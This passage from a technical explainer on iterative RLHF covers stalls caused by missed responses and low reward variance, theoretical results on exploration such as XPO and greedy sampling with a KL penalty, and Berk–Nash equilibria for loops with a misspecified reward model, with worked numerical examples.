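With any positive β and bounded rewards, the exact policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can generate. C will eventually appear, so the stall is a long delay rather than permanent incomplete learning. Without a KL penalty, a greedy policy would always generate B, so every pair would contain two copies of B and the loop would never sample C.

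The default score of 0 is an assumption, and a neural reward model would infer C's score from similar responses. If C resembles B and gets a score of 1, the update makes C more common, and it appears after about 200 pairs. If C resembles a response that raters dislike and gets a score of −1, it appears after about 610,000 pairs. Each point of reward changes the wait by a factor of about 55, so generalisation can almost remove the stall or make it far worse. In a project with thousands of prompts, responses like C may also appear for other prompts, even if only one pair is labelled per prompt.

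### An accurate reward that gives little gradient

The exact update would find C at once if the reward model scored it correctly. Real training changes the policy in small steps and can stall even then. In the simplest policy, each response has one adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. At the start of training, the gradient for response y is

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

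A response therefore gets a strong push only if it's reasonably common and its reward differs from the average. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.02 and 3, and the reward model has learned them exactly. The exact update with β = 0.25 would raise C's share to 99%. But C is rare, and A and B, which make up 99.9% of the outputs, have almost the same score, so the whole gradient is about 40 times smaller than when B's reward is 1.

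Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this problem by the reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Their main theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. This time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the lower bound tenfold. The bound holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true one, and for any policy that picks each token with a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. The proof shows that the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

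Learning can stall even with an accurate reward model, because accuracy measures only how often the model ranks two responses correctly. A model can rank every response correctly while giving them all nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove, for policies with a separate logit for each response, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at raising the true reward. In the same setting, a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good response much higher than all the others. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, since different policies concentrate on different responses.

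To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and used a larger reward model in place of human raters. They trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. A sixth was perfectly accurate because it used the larger model's scores, with the gaps between them shrunk but their order unchanged. The table shows the models trained on the two most extreme mixtures, the sixth model and the larger model, all on the same scale.

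| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on the dataset's outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking with small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Larger model that stands in for raters | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but with small gaps between their rewards raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect reward model even worked better than training directly on the larger model's scores. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

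These correlations come from only six reward models, and the team built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general. The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so it didn't produce the largest gains in the true reward.

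The first two rows of the table are encouraging for repeated training. Learning from the policy's own outputs doubled the reward variance and improved accuracy on those outputs, and the loop supplies such data in every round. But if raters choose between A and B almost evenly, a correctly fitted reward model must score them almost alike, even with fresh labels.

### Outputs that are too alike

Reward variance can also be low because the policy writes nearly the same response every time. The reward model may clearly separate good responses from bad ones, but the policy seldom produces both. The covariance formula implies that small changes in the reward barely change such a policy.

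Razin and colleagues note that gradients vanish when a policy is nearly deterministic, but they consider this of limited relevance to RLHF because language models rarely reach that state. A less extreme loss of variety can still matter. Two answers may differ in wording but share the same structure and mistakes, and comparing them then gives no information about other structures or about answers without those mistakes.

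Incomplete learning can itself cause this loss. In the three-response example, the update that misses C reduces the share of pairs with two different responses from 48% to 5%. It also reduces the reward variance from 0.25 to 0.03, even though the scores of A and B are correct and remain one point apart.

The reference policy may also lack variety from the start, for example if developers trained it on demonstrations in a single style. If the reference policy produced C once in ten million responses instead of once in 1,000, the ideal policy with β = 0.25 would still give C a probability of less than 0.1%. Even a perfectly accurate reward model wouldn't move the loop away from B, so the developer would need a smaller β or a different reference policy.

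### Measuring which cause is at work

Data from the loop alone can't reveal a good response that the policy no longer writes. To find one, a developer has to obtain responses from elsewhere, such as people, other language models or earlier policies, and ask raters to compare them with the policy's own. In the three-response example, the reward model would predict that raters prefer B to C 73% of the time, but they prefer C 88% of the time. An error in that direction is evidence of incomplete learning. The test works only if the outside responses include something like C.

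If the reward model passes this test, the developer can sample perhaps ten responses to each prompt and measure how much they differ in wording and in the features that raters care about. Nearly identical responses suggest that the policy has lost variety, while varied responses with nearly equal scores suggest that the reward is flat. Reward variance is low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

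| Measurement | Incomplete learning | Flat reward | Loss of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on good responses from elsewhere | Poor | Good | Good |
| Variety of the policy's responses | High or low | High | Low |
| Reward variance over those responses | High or low | Low | Low |

When the reward model gives the policy's usual responses similar scores, raters' choices between those responses show whether the scores are accurate. If raters clearly prefer some of the responses, the differences in score are too small. If their choices split almost evenly, the responses are about equally good, and improvement depends on rarer ones.

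A developer can also keep training the policy on the same reward model. If a flat reward caused the stall, the policy should slowly improve. If the reward model underrates C, further training will make C rarer. Slow convergence from strong positive feedback can also resemble a stall, but in that case the reward fitted separately to each round keeps moving in the same direction.

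## How much exploration does the loop need?

Exploration means trying responses whose reward is still uncertain, even if others currently look better. In RLHF it lowers reward now but may prevent incomplete learning. Theorists reach different conclusions about how much the loop needs. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that a loop without deliberate exploration can take exponentially long to find a good response. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a loop with a KL penalty learns quickly by simply optimising the latest fitted reward. The results are compatible because the second bound contains a constant that grows exponentially as β, the weight of the KL penalty, shrinks.

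### Regret, sample complexity and coverage

A policy's value, J(π), is its average true reward minus the KL penalty. Regret adds up what the loop loses by not using the best policy π* from the start:

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)], for t from 1 to T

Most of the theorems assume a refit after every comparison, so T counts comparisons. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

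In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, and β is 0.25. The best policy has a value of 1.31. If the first batch misses C and the reward model scores it 0, the next policy has a value of only 0.78, a loss of 0.53 per response that continues until a batch includes C.

Without a KL penalty, an error of δ in the reward gap between two responses can make the policy choose the wrong one and lose up to δ. With a penalty of strength β, the loss is at most δ²/(8β), because the error shifts the policy's probabilities only slightly. If the error shrinks like 1/√t after t comparisons, the loss shrinks like 1/t, and the total loss over T comparisons grows like log T instead of √T. Reducing the loss tenfold then takes roughly 10 times as many comparisons instead of 100 times.

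The bounds also depend on coverage. The simplest coverage coefficient is the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all responses y and all policies π that training might produce. In the example it is about 1,000, because training could raise C from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The exact policy update can't multiply any probability by more than exp(reward range/β), here exp(3/0.25) or about 163,000, so the coefficient can't exceed that. If C had a reference probability of one in ten million, the coefficient would be about 160,000.

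Xie and colleagues instead use coverability, which compares the policies with the sampling distribution that covers them best rather than with the reference policy. With three responses, coverability is at most 3 however rare C is, because sampling each response a third of the time would cover every policy.

### Optimism, step by step

The standard method of exploration is optimism in the face of uncertainty. In each round, an optimistic algorithm

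1. fits a reward to all the comparisons so far;
2. keeps every reward whose predictions for those comparisons are close to the fitted ones;
3. finds the reward in this set that promises the highest value, and deploys the best policy for it;
4. collects new comparisons, which rule out some of the remaining rewards.

If the prediction of high reward is correct, the policy does well. Otherwise, the new comparisons reveal the mistake. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the algorithm has to measure the predicted reward against a baseline, such as the reference policy's average reward.

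For a linear reward, this roughly amounts to adding a bonus to each response's score:

bonus = c × √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

Here d is the difference between the response's features and the reference policy's average features, Σ measures how much the past comparisons varied in each direction, and c sets the strength of the bonus. A response gets a large bonus if it differs from the average in a direction that few comparisons have covered.

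Suppose the first batch misses C, so its fitted score is 0. The table shows how a bonus changes the next batch.

| Bonus on C | C's share of responses | Pairs containing C, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.24% | 5 |
| 2 | 12% | 221 |
| 3 | 88% | 985 |

With a bonus of 2, about 200 of the next 1,000 pairs compare B with C. These pairs give an estimate of the gap between B and C with a standard error of about 0.2, so the next policy can be close to the ideal one. Even while exploring, the policy with the bonus loses 0.38 per response, less than the 0.53 lost by the policy that ignores C.

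If C's true reward were 0, the policy without a bonus would already be the best one. The bonus would reduce reward by 0.20 per response for one round, after which the comparisons would show that C is worse than B.

Language models can produce far more untried responses than this, and most of them are bad. If untried responses were 1% of the reference policy's outputs and each got a bonus of 2, they would make up 57% of the next batch. Optimism is therefore practical only if judging one response also reduces the uncertainty about many similar ones. The bounds measure this with the eluder dimension, which describes how often a model that fits all the old data can still be wrong about new data. For a linear reward, this dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

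### Two algorithms that explore deliberately

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) fit a pairwise preference model without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Their algorithm uses two policies. The main policy is the Nash equilibrium under the fitted preferences, so no rival policy can beat it once the KL penalties are included. The second policy, the "enhancer", is chosen so that plausible preference models disagree most about how its responses fare against the main policy's. Raters then compare a response from each policy.

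The guarantee assumes that the true preferences belong to a known finite set of N candidates. The algorithm runs for T rounds, where T is about twice the eluder coefficient (a version of the eluder dimension), and collects

m = 18T log(2TN/δ)/ε²

comparisons in each. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the main policies is then within ε of the equilibrium. The batches can be very large. Even if T were 10 and the logarithm only 20, ε = 0.05 would require 1.44 million comparisons per round. The algorithm also has to compute an exact equilibrium and search all policies for the most uncertain one. For neural networks, Ye and colleagues replace both steps with approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

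Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, is closer to ordinary practice. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then minimises the DPO loss plus

α × Σ log π(ỹ)

where the sum runs over all the responses ỹ drawn from the reference policy so far. This term moves probability away from responses that the reference policy has already produced. In the three-response example, comparisons between A and B say nothing about C's score. If C hasn't appeared, the extra term therefore raises its probability as far as the set of allowed policies permits.

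The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the set Π of allowed policies contains the best one, and that |log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V/β for some constant V. With a suitable α, the best policy found in T rounds then falls short of π* by at most the order of

(V + R) × e^{2R} × √(K log(|Π|T/δ) log²(T)/T)

where R is the reward range and K the coverability. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the bound has no factor of exp(1/β).

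The developer has to minimise the loss exactly, but the extra term can make the loss non-convex even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as β shrinks. Coverability can also be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is useful only if the allowed policies share a lot of structure.

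Xie and colleagues compare XPO with online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and adds no bonus. For every β below about 0.087, they prove that a problem with just two responses exists in which, with constant probability, every policy from online DPO falls short by at least 1/8 for the first

½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds. This is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The reason is the same as in the three-response example: the reference policy rarely writes the better response, and nothing encourages the loop to try it.

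### The case for greedy sampling

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first proved that optimism with a KL penalty achieves logarithmic regret without any assumption about coverage. Their bound is of the order of

(1/β) × d × log(NT)

where d is the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate rewards. Their algorithm observes numerical rewards, not comparisons, although they expect the result to carry over.

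Wu and colleagues remove the bonus. Their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, uses the exact KL-penalised policy for it, and draws one response from that policy and one from the reference policy. For Bradley–Terry preferences with rewards between 0 and 1, they state a regret bound of the order of

exp(1/β) × d × log(NT/δ)

The proof has two main steps. First, the loss in value is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the reward differences, which gives the logarithm. Second, the KL penalty keeps π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) for every response. Every candidate policy therefore covers the others to some extent, so a reward that is accurate on one policy's outputs can't be arbitrarily wrong on another's.

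The exponential factor comes from converting errors from one policy to another. The detailed proof actually gives exp(2/β), and for general preferences the exponent rises to 9/β. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether these factors are necessary.

They also simulated problems with six possible responses and five features. At β = 1, greedy sampling learned about as fast as optimism, with slightly higher regret. It also converged at β = 1/2 and 1/3. These are easy cases for greedy sampling, though, because with rewards between 0 and 1, even β = 1/3 keeps the policy from changing any response's probability by more than a factor of about 20.

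### Testing both sides on the example

In the three-response example, the rewards span 3 points, so the factor exp(1/β) becomes exp(3/0.25), or about 163,000. The factor in the proof is the square of this, about 26 billion. A policy can't lose more than 6 points of value per comparison here, so the bound gives no useful information about the first ten billion comparisons.

The floor on probabilities is just as weak. It guarantees only that the trained policy produces C at least once per 163 million responses on average. If the loop relied on this floor, finding C could take 81 million pairs.

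Greedy sampling does much better in practice because it draws one response in each pair from the reference policy. C appears in one in 1,000 of these responses, whatever the reward model's errors, so it turns up after about 960 pairs on average, compared with 11,200 when both responses come from the misguided policy. With β = 0.1, the averages are about 1,000 and 4.4 million. Drawing one response from the reference policy is a form of exploration, and much simpler than computing a bonus.

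The KL penalty also helps by limiting how rare an important response can be. For C to make up half of the ideal policy's outputs when β = 0.25, its reference probability must be about 1 in 7,300. If C is much rarer than that, the loop can miss it without losing much. But when β = 0.1, C could have a reference probability of 1 in 1.2 billion and still make up half of the ideal policy's outputs. Finding it by sampling from the reference policy would be hopeless.

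A simple case suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid an exponential factor entirely. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 1, and the better one has a reference probability of exp(−1/(2β)). The ideal policy would nearly always choose the better response, but at β = 0.05 the reference policy produces it only about once in 22,000 responses. If the reward model scores it 0 until it first appears, the loop loses about 0.5 per comparison until then.

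Optimism has large constants too. XPO's error bound contains e^{2R}, so the number of comparisons grows with e^{4R}. With R = 3, e^{4R} is about 163,000, the same as exp(R/β) at β = 0.25, so XPO's bound has no clear advantage there. At β = 0.1, e^{4R} stays the same, while exp(R/β) rises to about 10 trillion.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Source of exploration | Comparisons needed for error ε | Explicit factor from β |
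|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Comparisons | Second policy that seeks uncertainty | About 1/ε² | None |
| Xie and colleagues | Comparisons | Bonus and reference responses | About 1/ε² | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Numerical rewards | Bonus | About 1/ε | 1/β |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | Reference responses | About 1/ε | exp(2/β)/β |

The last row uses the factor from the proof for Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1. If β is large and the reference policy already writes good answers occasionally, greedy sampling with some reference responses is probably enough. The case for an exploration bonus is strongest when β is small and the best responses are rare.

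### What the base model has to supply

The bounds cover the number of labels and assume that the computation can be done. In XPO's theorem, for example, the optimiser can move probability directly to a response that no policy has ever produced. But a language model trained by reinforcement learning learns from responses it has sampled, so a bonus on C has no direct effect until the model samples C. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) is about this computational role of the base model, the model from which training starts.

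If the base model writes C once in 1,000 responses, a developer can generate a few thousand and send only the unusual ones to raters, which requires few labels. If it writes C once in ten million responses, the developer would have to generate about ten million for that prompt, even with a perfect rule for choosing which ones to label. Optimism can therefore reduce the number of labels needed far more than the number of responses. A neural policy may need fewer responses if it generalises, for example if a bonus on other worked examples also makes C more likely.

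Ye and colleagues argue that coverage is poor in practice. They cite Bai and colleagues' training runs, in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the starting policy's exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. With differences this large, a fixed dataset from one model is unlikely to contain the other's typical responses.

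These figures overstate the problem for a reward model. They compare the probabilities of exact strings, but a long answer has many paraphrases that raters would judge alike. The data need to cover the features that affect the raters' choices. The coverage coefficient in Ye and colleagues' theorem for fixed datasets partly allows for this, because it compares prediction errors instead of probabilities.

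### What bonuses gained in experiments

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They ran three rounds with large batches, used a preference model in place of human raters, and compared XPO with the same procedure without the bonus. The table also includes a model from an earlier project that trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, which requires generating four times as many responses.

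| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test chat responses, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. XPO was slightly behind after one round and ahead after three, as one would expect if exploration hurts performance at first and helps later. But the final gains on the chat tests are only 2.0 and 2.3 points, and Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move such results by 3 to 4 points. Generating more responses and choosing among them gave better results on two of the three tests without any formal bonus.

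Ye and colleagues report a larger gain from three rounds of their method, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. The resulting model beat one trained on a fixed dataset 78% of the time, as judged by the preference model that supplied the labels, and scored 17.7 on AlpacaEval 2 compared with 9.4. However, the enhancer they used in practice picks the best of four responses from the main policy and doesn't select for uncertainty. The comparison also changes several things at once, including whether the policy gets fresh labels, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploration.

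## Can the loop settle on a wrong reward model?

Exploration supplies informative comparisons, but a misspecified reward model can't represent all the information in them. Even with unlimited labels, the loop may settle on a wrong reward model because no other setting of its parameters better fits the labels on the resulting outputs. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium, after John Nash and Robert Berk, a statistician who studied what people learn from fixed data when their model is wrong.

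### When belief and behaviour support each other

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, survey research on the concept, which they introduced in 2016. A Berk–Nash equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

- The agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief.
- The belief gives weight only to parameter values that best fit the data this behaviour produces.

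The best-fitting model minimizes the KL divergence between the true distribution of outcomes and the distribution it predicts, averaged over the agent's actions. This divergence measures the model's error, unlike the KL penalty, which measures how far a policy has moved.

In RLHF, the policy corresponds to behaviour, the reward model to belief, and raters' choices to outcomes. At equilibrium, the policy maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty, and the reward model minimises the average log loss on pairs of the policy's outputs, which also minimises the divergence. If each policy's outputs have a single best-fitting reward model, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a stable point under the exact policy update, and vice versa. The economic concept is broader because it allows belief to be spread over several models that fit equally well, and behaviour to alternate between actions that seem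 equally good.

One of the survey's examples is an overconfident worker whose average output is (ability + effort) × return. Effort a costs a²/2, so the best effort equals the return. Suppose ability and return are both 1, but the worker is certain that ability is 2. At an effort of 1, output averages 2, so the worker infers a return of 2/3. Effort then falls to 2/3, output falls too, and the estimated return drops again. The process settles at an effort of 0.62, where the worker predicts average output exactly but still underestimates the gain from working harder, and so works 38% less than would be best.

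In a self-confirming equilibrium, an older concept, an agent's beliefs are correct about everything its behaviour reveals but may be wrong about the rest. The earlier policy that missed response C is an example. A few comparisons with C would correct its reward model, whereas under misspecification new data may only move the error elsewhere. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, note that the two concepts coincide when the agent's model can represent the truth.

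*Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022) analyses a case of this kind, in which players learn a parameter from a finite list that includes its true value. Beliefs and strategies converge with probability one, provided the strategies would converge if beliefs were held fixed. The final beliefs correctly predict the payoffs of the strategies in use but may be wrong about the payoffs of others. If payoffs are concave, however, trying strategies close to the current ones is enough for players to reach the equilibrium they would reach with full information.

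### How the starting point selects the outcome

If an agent's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, the starting belief and early luck help determine which one the agent reaches.

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who chooses zero, medium or high effort. The true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10. The agent believes they are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, plus an unknown skill level between −1/4 and 1/4 that shifts all three equally. After many periods of zero effort, the agent sees success 1/12 of the time and concludes that its skill is at the minimum. That belief fits the data perfectly, but it puts the chance of success with high effort at only 5/12, too low to justify the effort. After many periods of high effort, the agent estimates a high skill level and keeps choosing high effort. Both outcomes have a positive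 probability from any starting belief that doesn't rule out any skill level.

An equilibrium is uniformly strict if its action is the only best choice under every belief that best fits the data. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general theorem that these are exactly the equilibria that attract learning from all nearby beliefs. For any probability below one, the agent settles on the equilibrium action with at least that probability if its starting belief is concentrated closely enough on the best-fitting models.

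An agent that starts with more distant beliefs may never get there. In another of their examples, a central bank would benefit from pegging its currency to the dollar, but it starts out nearly certain that a peg would attract speculators, so it never tries one and never learns that it would be better off. In RLHF, the reference policy and the first batch of labels could likewise determine where the loop settles.

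### Learning that never settles

Some agents never settle, even when they pool all their past data. Esponda and Pouzo describe one such agent, a seller who can charge only 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, which fits the line 42 − 4 × price. But the seller considers only lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between −3.5 and −3.

If the seller always charged 2, the best-fitting line would be 40 − 3 × price. This line predicts a revenue of 100 at a price of 10 and 68 at a price of 2, so the seller would switch to 10. If the seller always charged 10, every best-fitting line would predict a revenue of more than 53 at a price of 2 and 20 at a price of 10, so the seller would switch back. The price therefore never converges, but the share of periods at each price converges, and in the long run the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36.

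Ties between models can also prevent convergence. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a seller believes that customers' valuations are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10, when they are really spread between 3 and 7. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The two models predict 37.5% and 62.5%, so they are equally wrong, and chance determines which one fits the data better at any moment. A price of 5 is best only under the higher range. Sooner or later, a run of poor sales makes the seller confident in the lower range, and the seller cuts the price. The price therefore can't settle at 5, even though that is the example's only Berk–Nash equilibrium.

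Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning* that learning converges in a class of problems where actions and beliefs vary continuously. The agent's belief must reduce to a single number, and the t-th observation must move it by a step of about 1/t. The agent must also be able to explain every observation, and can misread each one by only a limited amount. The belief then converges with probability one to a point where new observations would push it back if it moved to either side. This property is the counterpart of expectational stability. Equilibria without it exist, but the belief has zero probability of converging to them.

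One of their examples shows how much continuity matters. Demand is 6 − 3 × price on average, but a firm believes that it is θ − price and tries to learn θ. Its best price is then θ/2. If the firm considers a continuous range of values, its estimate of θ settles at 3 and its price at 1.5. It predicts its average sales correctly at that price, but it would earn a third more at a price of 1. If the firm instead thinks that θ must be either 2 or 4, it never settles. When it believes 2, it charges 1 and sells 3 units, which is what it would expect if θ were 4. It then charges 2 and sells nothing, which is what it would expect if θ were 2, so it switches back and the cycle repeats.

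In RLHF, the KL penalty ensures that the exact policy changes continuously with the reward, which makes convergence more likely. Cycles are more plausible when the penalty's coefficient, β, is very small, though pooling may still prevent them.

### When small errors matter most

A slight misspecification can do great damage when the data are weak. The survey describes a person learning about their own ability, θ, by doing tasks. The chance of success is aθ plus a base rate, where a is effort. The person puts in effort only to learn, so a approaches zero as they become certain.

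Suppose the base rate is 0.21 but the person believes it is 0.20, and ability is 0.4 but the person thinks it could be 0.6. At an effort of 0.02, the true chance of success is 0.218. An ability of 0.4 predicts 0.208 and an ability of 0.6 predicts 0.212, so the wrong ability fits better. The correct ability would fit better at higher effort, but the person has become certain and no longer makes that effort. Esponda and Pouzo report a theorem by Mira Frick and colleagues under which beliefs in this setting converge to the highest possible ability, whatever the true ability is and however small the error in the base rate.

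Something similar could happen to a policy whose outputs have become nearly alike. The real differences in quality are then small, so a slight labeling bias that the reward model doesn't account for could determine which outputs it scores higher.

### When a poor fit does no harm

A wrong reward model may still point the policy in the right direction. Suppose each output is a number y from a normal distribution with mean m and fixed variance s², and the true reward is any smooth function R(y). As in the earlier number-line example, raters report exact differences in reward, and the reward model is a straight line fitted by least squares. Its slope is the covariance of y and R(y) divided by s². A result called Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts, turns this into

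fitted slope = average of R′(y)

where R′ is the slope of the true reward. Raising m by a small amount raises every output by the same amount, so the average of R′(y) is also the rate at which the policy's average true reward, A(m), changes with m. The fitted slope is therefore A′(m), the gradient that a developer who knew the true reward would follow.

With a fixed reference policy at mean 0, the KL penalty adds a pull of m/κ towards the start, where κ = s²/β as before. If the policy moves a fraction α of the way to its new optimum in each round, the change in its mean is

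ακ × (A′(m) − m/κ)

The expression in brackets is the gradient of the true reward minus the KL penalty. With small enough steps, the loop improves the true objective even if the straight line fits the reward poorly. At a stable point, no small change in the mean would improve the policy. This is why the stable point in the number-line example had the same mean as a policy trained on the true reward. The straight lines fitted earlier to short and long answers were also useful because each rose towards the raters' preferred length.

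The argument extends beyond normal distributions. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the exact update reweights responses using those same features, the fitted weights give the direction of steepest ascent in the true reward, with distance measured by KL divergence. This is exact only for a least-squares fit to reward differences. Bradley–Terry fitting gives less weight to pairs with a large reward gap, so its fitted weights are close to the gradient only if most gaps are small.

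### Stopping at the smaller peak

Following the right gradient doesn't guarantee a good destination. Suppose the true reward has a bump of height 1 at y = 1 and another of height 3 at y = 5, each shaped like a normal curve with variance 0.25. The policy also has variance 0.25, so its average true reward is

A(m) = 0.71 × (exp(−(m − 1)²) + 3 × exp(−(m − 5)²))

This has peaks of about 0.7 near m = 1 and about 2.1 near m = 5, with a low point between them at about m = 2.84.

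The policy starts at m = 0. Suppose the penalty applies to the distance from the previous round's policy, which leaves out the pull of a fixed reference, and each round moves the mean by 0.4 times the fitted slope. The first slope is 0.52, so the mean moves to 0.21. It reaches 0.97 after six rounds and stops near 1, where the average reward is a third of what is available near 5. With the mean there, only about one output in a billion exceeds 4, so the labels contain practically no information about the higher bump, and refitting still gives a slope of zero.

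Misspecification is only part of the problem. Gradient ascent on the true reward with small steps would stop at the same place. A more flexible reward model could fit the first bump accurately and still provide no information about the second. Trying outputs close to the current ones is enough when payoffs are concave, but it doesn't help here because this reward isn't concave.

With small steps, the loop reaches the lower peak from any starting policy below 2.84 and the higher peak from those between 2.84 and 5. A similar split occurs in one of Heidhues and colleagues' examples, where people mistake the effects of their own spending for the strength of the economy. Depending on early observations, their beliefs become too optimistic or too pessimistic, with equal probability.

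More varied outputs can remove the trap. With a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the policy's average reward has only one peak, near m = 5, and small steps from 0 lead there. The average reward at that peak is 0.96, because most outputs miss the narrow bump. A developer could then reduce the variance to raise the average to about 2.1.

### A feature the reward model can't see

The gradient argument also requires the reward model to account for everything the policy can change. Suppose an answer's presentation score y averages q and its accuracy score z averages 1 − q, where training can adjust q between 0 and 1. The two scores vary randomly and independently around these averages. Raters' true reward is y + 2z, but the reward model can use only y.

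Among answers from any one policy, each unit of presentation quality y adds exactly 1 to the reward, and accuracy looks like noise. The fitted slope is therefore 1 at every value of q. If the KL penalty is weak, training raises q from ½ to 1. The learned reward rises from 0.5 to 1, while the true reward falls from 1.5 to 1. Refitting on the new outputs gives a slope of 1 again, so the loop is stable at q = 1, the worst value. The best value, q = 0, would give a true reward of 2.

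The reward model correctly estimates the effect of presentation when accuracy stays the same. But this policy can improve presentation only by reducing accuracy, and the reward model doesn't account for that trade-off because the random variation among the policy's answers doesn't show it. If better-presented answers in that variation tended to be less accurate, the fitted slope would take the trade-off into account.

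Comparing outputs from different rounds can reveal the problem. If the random variation in y has a standard deviation of 0.2, and raters compare answers from the policies with q = ½ and q = 1, the best-fitting slope is about −0.5. The slope now has the right sign for choosing q, but the reward model would wrongly predict that raters like poor presentation. Giving the reward model a measure of the answers' accuracy would be a better solution.

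### How much carries over to language models?

These theorems mostly describe Bayesian agents with few parameters and an unlimited stream of data. The condition on possible limits is the part that best carries over to reward models. If a loop that trains on pooled data settles, the reward model must fit the final policy's outputs as well as its parameters allow. Esponda and Pouzo note that their results also cover agents who don't optimise, as long as their choices respond to their beliefs in a sufficiently regular way. On fixed data, maximum likelihood leads to the same best-fitting parameters as Bayesian updating. But a neural network's training may stop short of the best fit, and after a handful of rounds, the pool still contains many outputs from earlier policies.

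The proofs of convergence are harder to transfer. Heidhues and colleagues assume a belief that reduces to one number, though they conjecture that their methods extend to several dimensions if the agent observes enough to recover a signal about each. Fudenberg and colleagues assume finitely many actions, whereas language-model policies form a continuum. They point out that with a continuum, learning may not converge to an equilibrium even when the equilibrium meets their definition of uniformly strict.

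Large networks also have many parameter settings that give the same scores on the policy's outputs but different scores elsewhere. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) shows that a Bayesian agent's belief concentrates on the settings surrounded by many others that fit almost as well. For example, if one explanation requires a single parameter to take an exact value and another requires two, the odds in favour of the simpler one typically grow like √t. The simpler explanation can be false, and Jin constructs a case where an agent's behaviour cycles forever even though its model can represent the truth. He also applies the theory to agents that act on a neural network's predictions. However, developers don't compute a Bayesian belief over all settings, so ordinary training may select a different setting.

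Developers can also question their own model, which the agents in most of these theorems never do. A developer who finds that the reward model mispredicts raters' choices between outputs of different policies can add features, use a larger network or replace the reward model. For the worker, the equivalent would be questioning the assumed ability of 2, but average output at a constant level of effort gives no reason to do that.

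## Does it help if the policy allows for the next retraining?

In ordinary repeated training, each policy update treats the current reward model as fixed, even though the next reward model will be trained on the new policy's outputs. Some researchers have proposed updates that account for this retraining. Whether this improves the outcome depends on whether the policy's update accounts for the reward model's or the reverse, and on what raters compare.

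### Which model moves first?

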